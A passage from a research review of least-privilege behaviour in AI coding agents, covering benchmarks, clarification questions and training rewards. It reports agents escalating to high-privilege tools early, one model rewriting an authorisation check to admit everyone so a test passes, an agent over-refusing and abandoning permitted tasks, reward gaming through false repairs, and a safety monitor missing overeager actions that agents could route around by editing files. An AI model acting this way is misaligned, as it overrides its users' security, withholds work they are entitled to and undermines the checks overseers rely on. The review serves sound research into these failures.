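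| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The privilege labels reduced early escalation for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had almost none without them. The neutral labels didn't reduce it for any model and raised DeepSeek's rate to 30.7%, so the reduction came from the information about privilege rather than the extra text. Similar information also helped the models Xu tested choose narrower permissions.

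But the labels rarely stopped agents from eventually escalating. Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool at some point in 77.2% of tasks without labels and 73.0% with them. One task was to publish an article. Without labels, the model tried one ordinary tool and then forced the change with a high-privilege tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same high-privilege tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

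Knowing which tool is more powerful helps only if the model also prefers the weaker one. The instruction told the model to prefer the weaker tool, but it also advised retrying a failed tool, and retrying solves every task in this benchmark. The instruction's advantage over the labels may come largely from that advice.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the other direction, defaulting to too little privilege even without labels. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failures, often saying that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks without labels.

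### Why would the guess be permissive?

A model that doesn't know the right address range can avoid opening a port to everyone by writing a narrow rule and saying what it assumed, leaving a placeholder, or asking. Models do all of these at times. Claude, for example, left placeholders in Filieri and colleagues' tests. A Terraform file can also declare a variable with no value, which forces the user to supply the address range before anything runs. But such a file counts as a failure in an automatic test, as happened with some of the files in Vargas and colleagues' experiment.

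When an agent doesn't know the user's situation, a test can determine whether it chooses a permissive or a restrictive setting. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user reported that a test of an administrator page was failing with "unauthorized" and asked the agent to make it pass. The program's login check was unfinished and refused everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote it to admit everyone and left a comment where the real check should go. The agent didn't know who the administrators were and could have kept refusing everyone for that reason, but the test would have kept failing.

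*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Iha et al., 2026) also blames the objective more than the missing facts, because the objective rewards code that runs and does literally what the user asked.

Another possibility is that models treat the request as a demonstration. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" to its own code. The model may have interpreted the request as an exercise, or it may have copied the warning from tutorials, which often include one. In either case, it associated the code with the risk and still wrote the insecure version.

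Researchers could test this by giving models the same configuration request with different facts and no advice about security. In one version, the program would run only on the developer's laptop. In another, it would serve customers, and a third would specify neither. If the third version produced the same settings as the laptop version, the model would be assuming that the program was a demonstration. A fourth version would include the office's IP address range without mentioning the stakes. If the model then stopped writing open firewall rules, it would have lacked only the address range.

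### Asking before writing

None of the studies cited here measures how often coding models ask who should have access before they write a configuration. When other kinds of information are missing, models often ask too few questions. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one to three necessary facts from each of 419 programming problems and told the models to ask about anything unclear. The problems needed an average of 1.65 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, and 0.24 when it could reason first. GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions were not about the missing facts. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves when to ask miss necessary questions, while a method that compares several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones.

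Useful questions about infrastructure are harder to find because one request can lead to very different systems. In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 Terraform tasks as vague requests, such as a complaint that a database is slow for users in other regions. Models could ask a simulated user a fixed number of yes-or-no questions. The researchers scored how closely the models' resources and settings matched the intended ones, with 100% for an exact match.

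GPT-4o-mini scored 17.7% after asking five questions of its own and 18.5% after fifteen, so the ten extra questions barely helped. The researchers' method drafts several configurations, finds where they differ and asks about the differences that split them most evenly. With this method, GPT-4o-mini scored 22.0% after five questions and 26.5% after fifteen. With five questions, the method raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 26.4% to 32.3%. These scores cover every kind of setting, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors gave too much access. About 90% of the configurations passed Terraform's own checks on the first attempt whichever method the researchers used, so a developer who relies on those checks wouldn't notice a wrong guess.

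Agents do stop to ask questions in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code stopped, based on 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access. The access requests were for what the agent needed, not about who should be able to reach the finished application. In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the production wording made little difference. When the target is unclear, the agent has an obvious question to ask, but a request for a database may not seem incomplete just because it doesn't mention who will use it.

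Each question takes some of the user's attention. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) treats needless questions as a minor burden, but its tests used a language model as the user, and a model doesn't tire of answering the way people seem to. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that experienced users turn on automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the rate for new users. Someone who approves nearly every request may stop reading them, and would then say yes to a question about a public database as quickly as to any other.

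Writing down assumptions takes less effort than asking the user about them. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), models produced better code on three benchmarks when they first turned the request into a requirements document, even without the user's help. The code improved further when they clarified the document with the user. For a firewall rule, the model could write "only the office can log in" at the top of its answer and let the user correct it.

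### When an open setting is reasonable

A database of invented records on a developer's laptop may need no password. Running a practice container as root does little harm if the container is deleted an hour later. Strict settings would slow these users down and protect very little.

How far this justifies an open default depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let p be the probability that the project is a local prototype, r the time lost to a needless restriction on a prototype, and L the harm from leaving a live service open, expressed as an equivalent amount of time. The average loss is (1 − p)L with an open default and pr with a strict one. If nine out of ten such requests are for prototypes and a needless restriction wastes 20 minutes, the strict default loses an average of 0.9 × 20 = 18 minutes, and the open default is better only if the harm from an exposed live service is equivalent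 to less than 180 minutes. That may be true of a page of test data, but not of a table of customers' addresses. Asking a question that takes one minute is better than either default unless the harm from exposure is equivalent to less than 10 minutes, provided that the user reads the question and answers correctly.

The calculation leaves out what people do when a strict setting blocks them. A beginner who sees "permission denied" may search for the error and paste in a rule that allows everything. This is a common argument for looser defaults, but none of the studies cited here measures how often beginners do this. Ma and colleagues did find requests in developers' logs and public posts that put convenience first, such as requests to turn off certificate validation.

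Even if many beginners react this way, a strict default leaves the system more exposed only when the beginner opens more than the model would have, such as every port instead of one. If the beginner opens only what the model would have opened, the strict default has wasted some time. A strict default therefore works best with an error message or a comment that names the smallest change needed.

Some restrictions don't make a prototype any harder to build or use. When Docker publishes a database's port with `5432:5432`, the port normally accepts connections through any of the machine's network addresses. With `127.0.0.1:5432:5432`, it accepts connections only from the same machine. A developer working on a laptop won't notice the difference, so the model can write the second version without knowing whether the project is a demonstration. If an application on another machine later needs the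 database, its connection will fail, and whoever sets up that machine will know which address to allow.

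## How could training change the default?

Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to use less privilege. Yang and colleagues tested this with AgentAlign, which uses synthetic multi-step examples to train agents against harmful tool use. They applied it to two small models, then scored each on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, and on their own benchmark, ToolPrivBench.

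| Model | Harmful score | Requests refused | Over-privileged tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4 | 0.0% | 68.8% |
| Ministral-8B with AgentAlign | 10.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with AgentAlign | 6.7 | 85.8% | 60.7% |

Both models became much safer on AgentHarm. But Ministral's over-privileged tool use fell by only 6.3 points, and Qwen's rose by 10.3 points, or about 56 of the 544 tasks. ToolPrivBench's requests are harmless, such as enrolling a student, and the agent may use all six tools, so learning to refuse requests for malware doesn't teach it which permitted tool to use.

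Yang and colleagues don't explain why Qwen got worse. The training may have made it less likely to give up after the first error, which could raise its over-privileged count because runs that end there aren't included in it. Results from two small models also can't show the effect of a frontier developer's much broader training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made over-privileged choices in the same tasks, perhaps because of some part of its training. Still, the result suggests that developers who want tighter defaults should train models directly on how much access to choose.

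### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. Researchers first used it to make ordinary program code more secure. SVEN (2023) trained small add-ons that steer a model toward secure code, and SafeCoder (2024) mixed security fixes into general instruction training. Security training often made the code less likely to work. According to *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, earlier methods often lowered a combined score for security and correctness by 14% to 54%.

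Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to configurations in *GENSIAC*. They started with about 196,000 public scripts for Ansible, Puppet and a similar tool, Chef, and took 11,000 in which a scanner called GLITCH found at least one of nine kinds of weakness. GPT-4 wrote an instruction for each script, and the researchers inserted a comment above each insecure line to name the weakness. The model was trained to write the commented script from the instruction in half of the examples, and to add the comments to the original script in the other half.

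The insecure line stays in the answer. For example, when one instruction asks for a new user with a particular password, the model learns to write that password into the file under a comment that labels it a hard-coded secret. Li and colleagues point out that a model often can't fix a weakness without more information from the user. That is true of a password, which has to be stored somewhere, but less true of a database that accepts connections on every network address, because the model could restrict it to the local machine and mention the alternative in a comment.

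The researchers fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, an open coding model from 2023, and measured how well it flagged weaknesses. They used an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's warnings that were right with the share of weaknesses it caught, and has a maximum of 1. When the model was writing scripts, fine-tuning raised its score from 0.276 to 0.771, compared with 0.549 for an early GPT-4. The table gives the scores for the six weaknesses where the model improved most.

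| Weakness flagged while writing | CodeLlama-13B before | After training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that reveal defects | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| No default case for unexpected input | 0.000 | 0.885 | 0.182 |
| Administrator rights by default | 0.000 | 0.688 | 0.667 |
| Unencrypted web connection | 0.000 | 0.636 | 0.452 |
| Open to every network address | 0.267 | 0.552 | 0.744 |
| Outdated cryptography | 0.200 | 0.522 | 0.720 |

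After training, the model scored highest on two weaknesses that have little to do with access. It still did worse than GPT-4 on settings open to every address.

These scores also don't measure a default, because the prompt told models to write a script, examine it and report problems. Li and colleagues chose that prompt because models told only to write a script rarely mentioned any weakness. A developer who doesn't ask for a review might see few of these warnings, and the study doesn't test whether the settings themselves became stricter.

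When the model was trained on only the inspection examples, which made up half of the full set, its score for inspecting scripts rose from 0.303 to 0.850, but its score while writing fell slightly, from 0.276 to 0.244. The model had learned to point out an open address in somebody else's script but not to flag one in its own. Training a model to recognise permissive settings may therefore do little to change its default unless it also practises writing files.

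The training carried over unevenly to other tools. Training on Chef and Puppet scripts raised the model's writing score on Ansible only from 0.371 to 0.417. Another system, GenKubeSec, covers Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. Chauhan describes it as a fine-tuned model that detects and repairs 169 kinds of misconfiguration, with a precision of 0.990 on about 277,000 configurations. Like a scanner, it works on existing files.

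### Rewarding the lower-privilege tool

Yang and colleagues instead trained agents in two stages to choose less powerful tools. In the first stage, the models learned from 1,994 example runs in which an agent compares its tools, recognises a temporary error and keeps to the ordinary tools. Qwen3.5-397B wrote these examples even though it made over-privileged choices in a third of the benchmark's tasks, so a model can apparently demonstrate this behaviour without doing it by default.

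The second stage was reinforcement learning on 1,199 other tasks, with eight attempts at each. Before small adjustments for length and efficiency, an attempt earned:

- 1 for finishing the task with ordinary tools only;
- 0.3 for trying all three ordinary tools without finishing that way, even if the agent then used a high-privilege tool;
- −1 for using a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones;
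- 0.1 for anything else, such as stopping after the first error.

A reward for success alone would give both kinds of tool the same score. If efficiency also counted, the reward could favour the powerful tools, which work on the first call in this training environment. Under Yang and colleagues' reward, retrying scores highest, followed by giving up and then escalating early.

After both stages, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use had fallen from 64.9% to 27.0%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and its version that reasons before acting ended at 18.9%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection. The largest loss was on tool selection, where Qwen3-4B fell from 79.4 to 76.1.

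In one task, a user wanted to correct the time on a published article, and the ordinary publishing tool was briefly unavailable. The untrained Qwen3-4B switched to an administrator's override. The trained version reasoned that the user might not have administrator rights and submitted an ordinary correction request. The request timed out, so it tried again and succeeded.

The trained models may have learned only to retry failed tools, rather than the broader principle of least privilege. In training, as in the benchmark, every ordinary tool fails once and then works, so retrying is enough to earn the full reward. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many benchmark tasks the trained models completed, so some of the improvement could come from giving up early. Even after training, Qwen3-8B chose excess privilege far more often than GPT-5.2, which the researchers hadn't trained this way.

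Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on their sandboxed terminal tasks, each of which has its own privilege limits. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a patch, for example, reading is enough and any change to a file counts as excess. If the task is to copy information from an online service into a database, the limits allow outside contact and writing. The reward for a run is

R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H − 0.20P − 0.75B − 0.12F<sub>r</sub> − 0.05F<sub>u</sub> − 0.05U.

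S is success, E is whether the agent gathered the evidence it needed, and H is a correct request for human help. P measures privilege beyond the task's limits, and B measures the severity of actions the sandbox blocked. The last three terms penalise forbidden reads, malformed actions and needless repetition.

After training on 1,500 tasks, the share of runs that finished correctly and within their limits rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the share with excess privilege fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Excess privilege was already rare, so most of the first gain came from completing tasks properly. These results are for the best of three training runs, which reached 97.6% on a smaller set of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other two.

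The training changed the default within this environment. When Tu and Tu removed the least-privilege wording from the prompt, the 97.6% figure stayed the same, and the share of runs with excess privilege rose only from 0.73% to 0.97%.

But it had almost no effect on ToolPrivBench, where the over-privilege rate was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them in ToolPrivBench's style. The rate fell to 38.1%, and the model completed more tasks than before (533 instead of 514), so the drop didn't come from abandoning tasks. Adding a least-privilege instruction lowered the rate further, to 26.7%.

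Least-privilege training in one environment had little effect in another until the training included similar tasks. Writing an access policy differs from choosing a tool at least as much as these two environments differ from each other. So there is little reason to expect either method to produce tighter configuration files unless the training includes writing them.

### Training on Terraform files and access policies

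In *TerraFormer*, Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen coding models to write and edit Terraform files. They took public files from GitHub and had a large commercial model repair those that didn't parse or couldn't produce a deployment plan. The same model wrote a request for each file and rules to check whether an answer meets the request. This produced about 152,000 examples of writing files and 52,000 of editing them.

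The models were first trained to reproduce the files, then trained with a reward. A malformed answer earned 0, and a well-formed answer that didn't produce a deployment plan earned 0.5. A well-formed answer that did produce a plan earned 1 plus the share of the request's rules that it passed. The table gives results for the larger, 14-billion-parameter model. TF-Gen is the researchers' own test set.

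| Test | Measure | Before training | After examples | After examples and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IaC-Eval | Files that meet the request | 15.5% | 24.2% | 31.4% |
| IaC-Eval | Checkov rules passed | 58.9% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| TF-Gen | Files that meet the request | 6.4% | 11.9% | 18.0% |
| TF-Gen | Checkov rules passed | 48.2% | 58.1% | 67.0% |

The share of Checkov rules passed rose in both stages, although Checkov wasn't part of the reward. So rewarding files that meet the request doesn't necessarily make them less secure. However, a deployment plan doesn't run the application, so leaving out a permission usually wouldn't lower the reward, and using a wildcard wouldn't raise it. The results therefore don't show whether training a model to make applications work would lead it to grant broad access.

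Checkov's score is also a poor measure of file quality. On TF-Gen, the small model Mistral-7B passed 65.7% of the rules, more than Claude Sonnet 3.7 (55.5%), although only 5.1% of Mistral's files could produce a deployment plan.

For access policies, a reward can count excess and missing access exactly. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, did this for Cedar, a language for access rules that a solver can analyse completely. Let G be the set of requests that a policy allows, D the requests that one check covers, and C the requests that the check's reference policy allows. There are three kinds of check:

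- a ceiling, G ∩ D ⊆ C, fails if the policy allows something it shouldn't;
- a floor, C ∩ D ⊆ G, fails if the policy refuses something it should allow;
- a liveness check, G ∩ C ∩ D ≠ ∅, fails if the policy allows none of the requests that C does.

In one scenario, finance managers may issue payments only during business hours, and the invoice must be approved unless the manager is on the company network. A model might write the network exception as a separate rule. That policy would fail a ceiling check because it would let a manager on the network issue a payment at midnight. A policy that refuses unapproved invoices even on the network fails a floor check, and one that refuses everything fails the liveness check.

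GPT-6 Astra wrote a policy that passed every check in 33.6% of 375 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 30.7%, although almost all of their policies were valid Cedar. Training on verified examples raised the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 2.7% to 42.9%. The scenarios spell out who may do what, so the results measure how accurately models turn stated limits into policies, not their defaults. The trained model also had an advantage because its training examples came from the same 44 subject areas as the test, and the same software built the checks for the examples and the test.

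Reinforcement learning added less. An answer scored 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise, and the training compared eight attempts at each scenario. In 38.6% of these groups, all eight attempts failed, so there was no difference in score to learn from. Zhou and colleagues then gave the model hints describing up to four of the checks that had failed most often, usually with an example of a request that its earlier policies had handled incorrectly. The model tried again with one hint at a time, and the training adjusted for the hint so that the model would learn to succeed without it.

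The hint method raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 42.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more scenarios, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 46.4% to 48.0%, or six more. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gain could be chance. Five other ways of using the checks as a reward raised scores by at most 0.8 points. On a separately built set of 221 scenarios, the hint method also beat supervised training alone, by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger.

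### What each reward favours

The methods differ most in the reward they give an answer that works but grants too much access. The table compares that reward with the rewards for a narrow answer that works and for one that doesn't. It leaves out small adjustments, and for Tu and Tu it assumes that the agent gathered its evidence, that P is 1 for the broad answer and that no other penalty applies.

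| Reward | Narrow and works | Broad and works | Narrow but doesn't work | When narrow attempts earn more on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never, at best a tie |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | −1 if used too early | 0.1 or 0.3 | Always |
| Tu and Tu | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | If they work more than 67% of the time |
| Jana and colleagues | Up to 2 | Up to 2 | Up to 2 | Only if a rule forbids the excess |
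| Zhou and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | If they ever work |

In the earlier example of a policy that needs five permissions, the narrow version worked 59% of the time. With Tu and Tu's weights, its average reward would be 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.59 ≈ 0.55, less than the wildcard's 0.60, so training would still favour the wildcard. Raising the weight on excess privilege from 0.20 to 0.25 would be just enough to reverse this. The right weight depends on how hard the narrow answer is to get right, so a weight that works for simple file tasks may be too small for access policies.

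A heavy penalty can instead make a model too strict. Under Yang and colleagues' reward, an agent scores higher by stopping after one error than by escalating early, which could teach it to abandon tasks that need more privilege. Tu and Tu's extra training included some tasks where escalating was correct, which should help prevent this. Rewarding security alone would be even worse. In the pilot study *SecureCodeRL*, every program passed the scanner, but only 5% passed even one functional test.

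Models can also satisfy a rule without reducing access. *TerraProbe* looked for false repairs of this kind. Jana and colleagues derive their rules from the request, so a request that doesn't mention access may produce no rule that a wildcard would break. Chauhan adds that their checks don't look for new faults that a change introduces. Zhou and colleagues' solver is harder to game because it compares the requests a policy allows, however the policy is written. But it checks only what its generated ceilings cover, so a policy that lets everyone delete records can still earn a full score if no ceiling covers deletion.

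A length penalty designed for program code may accidentally penalise tight policies. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* gives 2 points for code with no detected vulnerability, but subtracts 2 if the answer is more than 50% longer than the model's original. Suppose a model replaces the single wildcard line in a ten-line policy with eight actions on separate lines. The policy grows to 17 lines, or 70% longer, so the length penalty cancels the security points. The paper's training didn't include policies, but anyone reusing its reward for them would have to change the length penalty.

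The models trained in these studies are all small, with 3 to 27 billion parameters. A frontier model may already have most of the skill and only need to learn to use it without being prompted. In the earlier comparison of Terraform prompts, commercial models added many protections when the prompt advised them to. Frontier developers could train a model on the answers it writes with such advice, but remove the advice from the training prompts. They would need to discard answers that break the application, or the model would learn excessive restrictions along with the useful ones.

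### Supplying the rules as well

No training can teach a model which addresses a company uses or which staff may approve a payment. Zhou and colleagues tested how much an organisation's own examples help. Their trained Qwen3.5-9B solved 7.8% of 256 tasks about the access rules of one invented organisation. With a list of the properties each policy had to satisfy, it solved 58.2% without further training. After training on 1,024 examples from the organisation, it solved 94.9% without the list, although none of the test tasks repeated a combination of rules from training. The invented organisation had a fixed set of six actions, and real organisations would have less tidy rules.

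Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, found a similar effect for Terraform. After models received feedback on failed files and tried again, some files still broke rules about what the request intended. Showing the models the text of the rules could resolve 79% of those remaining failures. This partly reveals the answers, since the same rules are used to test the files, but a company with written rules for its cloud accounts can reasonably give them to the model. Jouini also used feedback from 80 attempts to improve the instructions, which raised success by 7.5 points without changing the model.

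Developers can also block actions while an agent works. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a second model to decide which actions to allow. Tu and Tu cite two tests of this model. In Anthropic's test, it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. In an outside test, it missed up to 81%, and 36.8% of actions fell outside what it checks. An agent can sometimes edit a file to make a change that would have been blocked as a command, which matters for configurations because a permissive setting is usually a line in a file.

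These figures describe actions that a safeguard failed to stop, so they are weak evidence about the settings a model writes by default. None of the studies cited here examines whether developers' published guidelines call for secure defaults, or whether system cards, the reports that accompany new models, measure them.

### A test for the default

A developer could measure the default before and after training by giving the model ordinary requests and checking whether its configurations grant more or less access than the task needs. A typical request would be to resize each uploaded photograph and save a copy. Two reviewers who haven't seen the answers should confirm that no request asks for an open or a protective setting, because many scenarios in Shaw's benchmark did.

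The researchers would then deploy each answer in a test account that enforces its settings, using fixed software versions so that the platform's defaults don't change between runs. They would need to test each setting with at least one action that must work and one that must fail.

| Setting | Must work | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| IAM policy | The function reads a photograph and saves a copy | The function deletes a photograph |
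| Firewall rule | An administrator logs in from the office | A stranger reaches the login port from elsewhere |
| Container | The program serves its page | The program changes a system file |
| Certificate check | The program connects to the real server | The program connects to a server with an invalid certificate |
| Database table | A user reads their own row | A signed-out visitor reads that row |

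For IAM policies, the researchers can also calculate sufficiency and tightness. They would find the needed permissions by elimination, as Filieri and colleagues did, while running rarely used parts of the application, such as a backup store. If several minimal policies exist, the test should accept all of them and measure tightness against the closest one that the model's policy contains.

Averaging sufficiency and tightness would be misleading. In the photograph example, `s3:*` has a sufficiency of 100% and a tightness of 1.9%, for an average of 51%. A policy that grants only `s3:GetObject` averages 75%, even though the function can't save anything. The main score should therefore be the share of answers that permit every required operation and block every forbidden one. Tightness is a useful second score for policies that work, if the comparison includes only tasks that both versions of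 the model solved. Otherwise, a model that solves only the easiest tasks could look tighter.

Some tasks, such as building a public announcements feed, should need open access so that a model that has learned to lock everything doesn't score well. In half of the tasks, the project files would contain the facts needed for a tight setting, such as the office's address range. The other half would leave those facts out, and the test would count guesses separately from relevant questions and variables left for the user to fill in. The results should also separate settings the model left out from those it wrote.

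A further set of tasks would use the repair test proposed earlier, in which an agent fixes an application whose policy lacks one permission.

Training should leave out at least one cloud provider and one configuration language. If the model improves only on the formats it practised, it has learned only those formats, as seems to have happened with tool choices. The test also needs several hundred different requests, since repeated answers to one request are little guide to how the model handles others. With 300 requests before training and 300 after, a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of answers that grant excess access would be nearly three times its standard error, while a fall from 30% to 27% could easily be chance.
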